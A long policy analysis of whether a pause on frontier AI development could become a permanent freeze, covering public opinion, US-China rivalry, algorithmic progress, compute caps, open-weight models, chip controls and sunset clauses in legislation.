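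A city's moratorium on new data centers hardly slows AI, because companies can build elsewhere and existing data centers keep running. A national moratorium would restrict the supply of compute much more. But complaints about power bills and water have practical remedies, such as making the companies pay for their own power plants. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, then began accepting applications again in 2022 under stricter efficiency rules.

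Worries about children usually concern particular products, so governments can respond with age checks, as Italy did with ChatGPT, or with limits on what a chatbot may discuss with a minor.

The danger for AI's supporters is that these groups join forces. Demonstrators in London marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Meta and Google DeepMind to protest against data centers and AI's effects on society and the environment. They called for a pause until legislation provided safety measures and democratic controls. Such a coalition can win a pause more easily than any one group could, but its members may disagree about when to end it. A government could satisfy the people worried about safety and still face opposition from those worried about jobs.

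### Is it dangerous to involve the public?

Bostrom compared public concern to "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control precisely. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wants to tell the public more about AI's dangers, disagrees. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), written in November, argues that involving the public "is not very dangerous" and complains that some of her colleagues treat ordinary people like a wild god that is risky to wake. Grace thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and doubts that a halt would last very long.

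The polls give her some support. Americans distinguish between slowing AI and stopping it, and many want both human control and innovation, which is close to what Amodei wants. Alexander gives another reason to doubt that the public would insist on a permanent ban. He thinks people who dislike AI enough to vote for a ban would turn against it once enforcement interfered with their laptops or gaming computers.

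But pollsters were asking about a danger most people have not experienced. After a disaster, voters might stop distinguishing between a slowdown and a ban, and politicians might act before voters calm down. Even then, a lasting ban would not be certain. After Fukushima, Japan went back to nuclear power, while Germany, which already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, gave it up. No movement against AI is that strong yet, but opponents of AI are gaining experience and local allies in the fights over data centers.

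## Would rival states keep a freeze from lasting?

Even if voters in one country wanted to stop AI for good, other countries could keep building it. Rivalry between states makes a worldwide freeze hard to start and even harder to maintain for generations. Rivalry is weaker protection against a freeze of ten or twenty years, because few countries can build frontier models. If the United States and China both stopped, no other country could soon take their place.

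### The incentive to defect

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett compares AI with tax havens. Governments would collect more tax if none of them undercut the others, but a country that cuts its rates attracts capital from everywhere else. Repeated international efforts have failed to get rid of the havens. Barnett argues that a country would gain far more from building advanced AI while others held back, so without a world government, some country would break the pause.

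States would be tempted to break a freeze, but that is harder than becoming a tax haven, which a country can do just by passing a law. Building a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. For now, the states that could defect are mainly the United States and China.

Whether rival states would want to break a freeze depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to hold back or build AI. If both hold back, each gets 100 points. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder gets 200 and the other gets 40. If both build and nothing goes wrong, each gets 80. If either state's AI causes a catastrophe, both get nothing. The table shows how many points a state can expect on average.

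| Risk of catastrophe if anyone builds | Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 100 | 36 |
| 10% | Build | 180 | 72 |
| 60% | Hold back | 100 | 16 |
| 60% | Build | 80 | 32 |

At a 10% risk, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 72 each, although each would have got 100 if both had held back. This is the situation Barnett describes. At a 60% risk, a state does best by holding back as long as its rival does the same. On these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. States that fear losing control of AI therefore share an interest in restraint, and inspections that let them trust each other could be enough to maintain it.

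A freeze that rival states keep out of fear should weaken as the fear fades, because each state would again gain by building AI. Rivalry should therefore end an outdated freeze sooner than a justified one, which counts against critics' worry that a halt would continue after the danger has passed. The main exception is if governments never learn that the danger has passed, perhaps because the halt also stopped the experiments that would show it.

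Treaties can also change states' incentives. David Manheim, arguing with opponents of a pause in 2023, gave the example of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at a modest cost, and advanced AI has no such substitute.

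### Can a pause be both unenforceable and permanent?

The same pause could not be both unenforceable and permanent, though some critics make both objections. AI development would continue if rivals ignored the pause, so a pause could last forever only if somebody enforced it.

Nora Belrose avoided the contradiction by presenting the two objections as alternatives. She thought governments were very unlikely to agree on a global halt, so a pause would probably cover only some countries and push the work into the others. If governments did establish a global halt, she thought the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Because many readers misunderstood her, she added a note at the top of her essay saying that her opposition was "disjunctive".

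Belrose's argument is consistent, but the surer someone is that a pause would fail, the less they can worry about a permanent freeze. Someone who is 95% sure of failure can give a permanent freeze at most a 5% chance. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at about 30–40% if enforcement worked. Assuming a 35% chance of tyranny in that case, and a 5% chance that enforcement works, the overall risk of tyranny is 1.75%. That is comparable to the 1–2% existential risk she assigned to a failure to align AI, but much smaller than Scott Alexander's estimate of 20%.

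Manheim complained that Belrose had not said whether by effective enforcement she meant a new global body with military powers or an ordinary treaty under which countries inspect one another. Belrose answered that she had allowed for a treaty but thought global government would very likely be necessary. Her estimate of 30–40% therefore rests mostly on that belief.

Manheim and Belrose also disagreed about how a temporary pause would lead to a broader agreement. Manheim wanted governments to start by monitoring compute and committing to an international system, and he said he was not proposing that a few countries just stop for a while. Belrose replied that calling a measure a stopgap does not guarantee a treaty will follow. If no treaty followed, the countries that had stopped would have to resume or fall behind.

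### A freeze in some countries only

A pause that fails worldwide could still last a long time in the countries that adopted it. The United States kept its restrictions on nuclear power and finished almost no reactors in the decades when China built dozens. Most of Europe likewise kept its restrictions on genetically modified crops while farmers in the Americas planted them.

A partial freeze like this could do serious harm even though it would not meet Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause. The countries that stopped would lose their AI industries and much of their influence over AI safety, while the most powerful systems would be built in countries whose governments were least willing to slow down.

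If other countries made progress with AI, those that had stopped developing it would face pressure to resume, as the United States faced pressure over drug approvals when William Wardell listed medicines that the British could get and Americans could not. But people in the countries that had stopped might be able to use foreign AI over the internet. They would then feel less of the loss, and their governments would face less pressure to end the freeze.

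A deal between only the United States and China could hold back frontier AI almost everywhere for years, without any world government. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. But the deal would also be easy to end, since either country could start building again on its own.

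### Would a lasting halt need a world police state?

Barnett admitted he was uncertain, but he believed a halt of more than a few decades would need a global police state because enforcement would get harder over time. Training gets cheaper every year, so more and more people could break the ban. Better training methods often come from small experiments and published papers, so to stop them governments would have to police what researchers write. Some countries might refuse to join, and the others might have to go to war to make them.

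Barnett illustrates what a global police state might be like by quoting an essay by Nick Bostrom about cheap technologies that could destroy civilization. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones whose recordings a computer checks for suspicious behavior. Officers at monitoring stations review anything it flags and can send a drone. Barnett fears that the damage would outlast the pause. He notes that people in the former East Germany are still more likely than other Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. He would still prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing that it was.

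Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, replied that people and governments would drop the pause before they accepted a police state, so the threat of tyranny would be a reason to expect the freeze to end. His reply is convincing for democracies that can foresee the choice, but less so if surveillance grows gradually, or if the governments in charge already watch their citizens closely and would welcome another reason to do so.

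Jeffrey Heninger, whose 2023 essay disputed Altman's and Alexander's gloom about a future without AI, thought instead that ordinary regulation could stop AI for a long time while the rest of society carried on much as before. Someone in 1978 who learned that American companies would start almost no reactors for decades might have predicted a nuclear war or an Orwellian state, but neither happened. Heninger also pointed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented much of the research though it is not explicitly illegal.

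Heninger thinks a banned field does not simply move abroad, because most innovation happens in a few cities that are hard to reproduce. Innovation needs capital, skilled people and a legal system that investors trust, and countries that flout international rules usually lack some of these. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before the West did, but their vaccines were less effective. He also thinks AI would be easier to regulate than many technologies because, at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work.

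This fits AI less well than vaccines. China already has AI companies only months behind the American ones, so the research would not have to move. Heninger's own list of successes includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union continued developing in secret after signing the 1972 treaty against them. That treaty has no inspections. An AI halt without inspections could fail the same way, with one government building in secret while the others kept their promises.

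Most of Heninger's evidence concerns halts of about fifty years, and he did not claim that it shows much about halts of a thousand years. He doubted that a police state would sustain a halt that long better than normal rules would. Either would last only if each new generation, or at least its elite, believed in keeping it.

If Heninger is right, a long freeze would be less terrible than Barnett fears but easier to maintain. Without an oppressive state to rebel against, people might accept it for as long as they accepted the decline of American nuclear power. Barnett's and Stein-Perlman's arguments together suggest instead that a freeze would become unbearable and therefore end. The evidence from other technologies favors Heninger for a freeze of a few decades. Beyond that, his case depends on training remaining expensive enough that governments can find the people doing it.

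### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Dario Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. TechRadar's news feature *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the AI employees' letter, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the warnings fearmongering.

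Chinese commentators suspected a trick. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Amodei had made this easier to believe by also urging the government to tighten controls on chip exports to China. In an interview that month, he said the toughest dilemma in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that by December he wanted the United States to pause only if China did too, and that he called the chances "very low".

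China's refusal may not be final. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attributed it to geopolitics and thought Beijing might change its position if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the table above, that would move China from the 10% rows towards the 60% rows. The Chinese government has also sought control over AI. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But it has approved hundreds of chatbots, so it seems to prefer obedient AI to no AI.

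Talks between the United States and China have made some progress. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

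The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

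None of this limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still matter, because a Chinese warning about a Chinese model would be much harder for Beijing to dismiss than an essay by an American executive. But the relationship depends heavily on two men. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump assured Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so any pause he agreed to would need his successor's support long before it reached ten years.

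### Chips and the American lead

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips abroad. Overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will face extra licensing requirements because buyers might pass the chips on.

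Chip controls could make a shared halt easier to enforce, since a government that knows where the chips are can look for forbidden training runs. But they also make China less willing to join one and give it a strong reason to develop chips that nobody else can cut off. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the United States will lose much of its power to enforce a freeze on China, or on anyone China is willing to supply.

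Estimates of the American lead seem to disagree. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap since 2023 have ranged from four to fourteen months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the smallest on record.

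Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in percent and in months can both be right. If the best American score on a test rises from 87 to 90 in eight months, a Chinese model that scores 87 at the end of that time is about 3% behind and also eight months behind. Neither figure includes the stronger models that American companies have not released. The gap also depends on the skill being tested. A joint British and American assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

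If China kept its present pace, the United States could pause for about seven or eight months before losing its lead. After a two-year pause, it would be more than a year behind. These estimates may overstate how quickly China would catch up, since Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Even so, an American president would be under heavy pressure to end a one-sided pause within a year or two. A lasting freeze in the United States alone is therefore unlikely while China is this close behind.

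### The nuclear comparison

Both sides cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls the treaty a failure because four more countries have the bomb. It gives the United States more credit for limiting the spread, since American allies mostly did without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. South Koreans are less sure of that now, and they overwhelmingly want their own.

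Supporters point to the many countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Of the four that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and Israel probably had its first weapons before the treaty existed. North Korea joined, cheated and left. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty. Manheim pointed out that the world had mostly contained nuclear weapons without a government like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no army, checks civilian nuclear sites with a few hundred inspectors.

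Nuclear nonproliferation is good evidence against the claim that only a police state can enforce limits on a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence that a worldwide AI freeze would hold. The five nuclear powers restricted other countries while keeping thousands of weapons themselves. A similar deal on AI would let the United States and China carry on while everyone else held back, so it would not freeze AI. There is also no obvious equivalent to American security guarantees. The United States could promise to protect Japan from a nuclear attack, but the United States and China would not trust each other for protection from superhuman AI.

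The treaty also shows how an agreement can become open-ended without anyone forcing its members to stay. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can still leave on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members had little to gain from leaving, because a bomb is expensive and makes neighbors nervous. A country that thought it could safely build advanced AI would have a much stronger reason to leave an AI freeze.

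## Would open-weight models and cheaper training wear a freeze down?

A freeze could weaken even if every government enforced it. Most proposals limit the compute that developers may use, but compute keeps getting cheaper, and developers need less of it each year to reach a given capability. A limit that keeps dangerous models out of reach in its first year might not do so in its tenth. How fast the limit weakens depends mainly on whether researchers could keep improving their methods without large experiments.

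### How quickly a tenfold price rise disappears

Matthew Barnett made this argument with rough numbers in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, but the price of computation kept halving every 2.5 years, it would return to its pre-ban level in about eight years.

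Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, shortens this a great deal. Barnett cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision had halved every nine months. With both trends together, the tenfold rise lasts only about two years. The general formula is

years = log 10 / (log h + log a)

where h is the factor by which hardware per dollar improves each year, and a is the factor by which the compute needed falls.

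Barnett chose his inputs in 2023, and newer estimates of progress are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data, is a factor of ten a year. He gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and fifty.

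| Inputs | Hardware per dollar, yearly gain | Compute needed, yearly fall | Time to cancel a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett 2023, hardware only | 1.3× | None | 8.3 years |
| Barnett 2023, both trends | 1.3× | 2.5× | 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI 2026, hardware only | 1.5× | None | 5.8 years |
| Epoch AI 2026, low estimate | 1.5× | 2× | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI 2026, best guess | 1.5× | 10× | 10 months |
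| Epoch AI 2026, high estimate | 1.5× | 50× | 6 months |

Ho calls the evidence for such estimates "pretty shoddy", and other researchers get lower numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of three or four a year. If it falls by a factor of three a year, the price rise would last about eighteen months.

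If a model cost $100 million to train before the ban and $1 billion just after it, cancelling the rise would only bring the cost back to $100 million, which is still too much for nearly everyone. Getting it down to $1 million would take almost four more years at Barnett's rates, or less than two at Ho's best guess.

### What happens to a fixed cap

Governments could also limit the size of training runs directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

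If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, then in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models with a run too small to need approval. Barnett thought 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, based on estimates of how much computing the human brain does. If he is right, even the treaty's absolute limit would not prevent human-level AI forever.

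Governments could lower the limits by a factor of three every year to keep up. After ten years, the limits would be about 59,000 times lower. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable.

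### Would progress continue during a freeze?

These rates come from years of record spending, which a freeze would cut. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. If developers weren't training larger models, chipmakers would have less reason to pay for the next generation of chips, although people would still buy chips to run existing models.

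The bigger uncertainty is how much limits on compute would slow progress in algorithms. If that progress comes mostly from small experiments, as Barnett thought, the limits would hardly slow it.

One study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested where the gains had come from. They took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than ten times. They estimated that others would add less than another factor of ten, for a total gain of less than 100 times in small models.

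Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Over eleven years, a gain of 22,000 times works out to about 2.5 times a year, and a gain of 100 times to about 1.5 times a year. Part of what looked like steady invention may therefore have been companies using the same few inventions at ever larger scale, and a freeze would stop that growth in scale.

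The main weakness is that these experiments were tiny. Epoch AI's Ho points out that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models. He also notes that AI had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of past advances and some small experiments. Three methods that work at any scale saved a combined factor of about 3.5, while the transformer saved a factor of 10 to 50 in large models. Small experiments can also miss a good idea. Researchers introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, in 2019 but tested it mainly on small models that were not short of memory, so its value became clear only later. Josephson expects limits on hardware to slow progress without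 stopping it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) by Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty. The paper lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimates the compute researchers used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the amount that would need approval under the treaty.

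Both findings can be true, because an idea can take little compute to develop and still help only in a large model. Peter Barnett also counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, and he left out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. The compute behind new innovations was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a strict cap might hinder future research more than it would have hindered past research. A freeze on compute would therefore probably leave researchers with many new ideas but no way to find out which ones work at scale.

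If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5 times a year, and hardware progress to half its recent pace, a tenfold price rise would last almost four years instead of ten months. That is still much shorter than the ten-year delay in Matthew Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 paper, uses a more extreme model, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Taken literally, the model implies that AI would stop improving if compute stopped growing, but this is an assumption that nobody has tested with a real halt.

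### What published weights change

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from circulation, because anyone may already have downloaded its trained parameters. Users can also modify it, for example by removing its safeguards with a little more training. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. A freeze that began tomorrow would not take this ability away from anyone who already has GLM-5.3.

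The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September. In its latest overall measure, from May, the gap had averaged four months since January. The true gap may be larger, since *How far behind are open models?* found that it is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that applies to Epoch's overall measure, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

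Running a model of a given quality is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on various tests had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

Running a model takes far less compute than training a better one. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. That is nearly six times the limit in the MIRI treaty, so people could keep using a model that nobody would be allowed to train again. They would probably still need a large cluster or much better methods to build a much stronger one.

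Published models make it easier to catch up. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities using 3% of the compute. This helps explain the high estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that somebody already has. During a freeze, developers would run out of better models to copy, so catching up would tend to stop near the level of the best model they could still use, unless somebody secretly trained a stronger one.

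If a freeze began before companies had trained a dangerous model, governments could concentrate on preventing large training runs. If somebody had already published one, governments would also have to control who could run it, which would mean monitoring many more computers. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, sees algorithms as one of the biggest uncertainties about an international pause. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithmic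 progress to slow during a pause but notes that AI systems doing the research could speed it up.

Algorithmic research is hard to police because it needs no large, conspicuous building. A government can ban it at home, and Carlsmith thinks a serious effort would deter most people. But the United States could not easily check that China had no secret team working on algorithms with whatever chips inspectors had missed. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research, even within one country, would be much more frightening than monitoring chips.

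Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These measures would work less well if AI systems could replace the researchers, since a secret project would then need very few people.

The chip supply chain is the strongest reason to think a freeze could last despite open-weight models and cheaper training. It depends on a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. A coalition that controlled the factories could count new chips as they were made, though it would still have to find those already sold.

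Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, especially if it tightened its limits as algorithms improved. He doubts that a pause could last for decades.

### Which freezes would erode, and how fast?

A fixed limit on training runs would probably become less effective within a few years if chip production and research continued, because developers could build more capable models without exceeding it and illegal runs would get cheaper. Such a limit is unlikely to become a permanent freeze unless legislators keep lowering it.

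A freeze backed by chip tracking could last much longer. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, about 94,000 times the sixteen that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, sixteen chips could match that data center in about five years. At three times a year it would take about ten years, and at 1.5 times a year about 28. These estimates are probably too short, because they assume that the rate of improvement could hold throughout and that a large model could be trained on so few chips.

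To last several decades, a freeze would probably also have to restrict chipmaking and AI research. If all sources of progress together lowered the cost of training by only 5% a year, they would take about 45 years to cancel a tenfold price rise. Governments could go further and dismantle the supply chain. Scher and colleagues decided against that, but estimate that a country might need a decade or more afterward to build the infrastructure for a forbidden project. Cheaper training would do little to end such a freeze, which could continue until governments lifted it or could no longer enforce it.

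## Would an expiry date written into the law prevent a permanent freeze?

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It would make a permanent freeze on AI much less likely but would not rule one out, because some "temporary" American laws have lasted for decades. It works best when the restriction has well-organised opponents and needs a separate vote to continue.

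### What changes when a law expires by default

A temporary law can contain the same rules as a permanent one. The law professor Jacob Gersen (2007) pointed out in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference is what happens if nobody acts. Opponents of a permanent law have to pass a repeal to end it, while supporters of a temporary law have to pass a renewal to keep it. This matters a great deal in Congress, where it is much easier to block a bill than to pass one.

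Members of the First Congress debated whether a tax on imports should have an expiry date. Elbridge Gerry warned that without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal.

Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 60% chance of wanting to keep a restriction on AI. Repealing a permanent law requires all three to want it gone, which has about a 6% chance (0.4³), so the law survives about 94% of the time. Renewing a law with an expiry date requires all three to want to keep it, which has about a 22% chance (0.6³). In reality the three often agree, which narrows the gap, while the Senate's filibuster widens it by requiring 60 of 100 votes for most bills.

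A sunset clause also makes a restriction easier to pass, since opponents have less to fear from a law that will lapse. It therefore affects two of the four premises of the critics' argument, raising the chance that governments adopt a restriction and lowering the chance that nobody ever reverses it. If it doubled the chance of adoption, it would have to more than halve the chance of permanence to reduce the overall risk of a permanent freeze. On the figures above, the first renewal vote alone would more than halve the chance of permanence.

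Gersen thinks legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognized risk. People often overestimate such risks, and politicians are under pressure to act before they have much evidence. An expiry date gives the fear time to fade and researchers time to learn more. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunset clauses usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. One of Gersen's examples supports Kysar, because Congress extended a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress also let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

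### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose Congress bans large training runs for one year, and each time the ban is about to expire there is a probability r that Congress renews it for another year. The ban's expected life in years is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

and its chance of lasting longer than ten years is r¹⁰. With terms of three years, the expected life is three times as long, and the ban needs only three renewals to pass the ten-year mark.

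| Term | Chance of each renewal | Expected life | Chance of lasting over 10 years | Chance of lasting over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 2 years | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 1 year | 90% | 10 years | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 95% | 20 years | 60% | 8% |
| 3 years | 90% | 30 years | 73% | 19% |
| 3 years | 95% | 60 years | 86% | 44% |

So an expiry date protects only weakly against Barnett's ten-year delay, but much more strongly against a permanent freeze. To have a 50% chance of lasting a century, a ban that must be renewed every year would need about a 99.3% chance of passing each vote.

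Treating r as constant is a simplification. Renewal might get harder each year as people forget the accident that led to the ban, or easier as legislators grow used to the ban and the companies that opposed it close or move into other work.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows r in advance, and averaging its possible values is misleading. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be popular, with r at 99%, or unpopular, with r at 80%. The average is 89.5%, which would give the ban only a 0.4% chance of lasting fifty years. But a popular ban would have a 60% chance of lasting that long, so the actual chance is about 30%. Most of the risk of a very long freeze comes from the possibility that the ban is popular.

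In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015), Jason Oh argued that the renewal of a temporary law also depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if it expired. If an AI pause expired and left no rules, a senator who wanted mild rules might vote to renew the pause as the lesser evil. The same senator would be more willing to let it lapse if a moderate licensing law were already in place. A legislature that wanted to avoid a permanent freeze could therefore pass the moderate law along with the pause.

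### What Congress has done with temporary laws

The federal ban on assault weapons shows that an expiry date can end a law even when most senators want to keep it. The ban took effect in September 1994 with a ten-year term. On 2 March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. Gun-rights groups then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote, and the ban lapsed that September. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed a repeal that most senators opposed.

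The surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lasted longer. Congress passed the act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set about half of the act's new powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, with the Senate voting 89 to 10. It kept an expiry date on Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, and renewed it repeatedly, sometimes for only a few weeks or months.

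In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next expiry date, in June 2015, kept Congress from ignoring the public's anger, according to National Review's *It's Time We Gave Every Law a Time Limit*. Congress ended the bulk collection and renewed the rest.

Section 215 finally lapsed on 15 March 2020, even though both houses wanted to keep it. The House had just voted 278 to 136 for a renewal, and the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16 in May. But President Trump threatened a veto, and the two houses never agreed on a text.

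Other temporary laws became permanent in form or in practice. In October 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access. Gersen noted that by 2003 Senator Frank Lautenberg was calling it a "supposedly temporary law". Congress extended the ban several times, once after letting it lapse for more than a year, and made it permanent in February 2016 in a bill the Senate passed by 75 to 20. Internet companies and their customers wanted the ban, while the states that lost revenue had less support in Congress.

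The most worrying precedent for critics of an AI pause is a ban on federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress first attached it to a spending bill in January 1996. The ban expires after each budget year, but Congress has renewed it every year for about three decades. Congress kept it even in 2009, when Democrats controlled both houses and President Obama had just loosened the rules on stem-cell research.

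If the embryo provision had had a 90% chance of renewal each year, it would have had only about a 4% chance of surviving thirty renewals, so the real chance must have been higher. The main reason is probably that the provision has rarely faced a vote of its own. Legislators who want to remove it have to reopen a huge spending bill that the government needs in order to keep running. The expiry date then does little to limit the ban, because its supporters don't have to win a separate vote to renew it. The similar budget provision on editing embryos has lasted since 2015.

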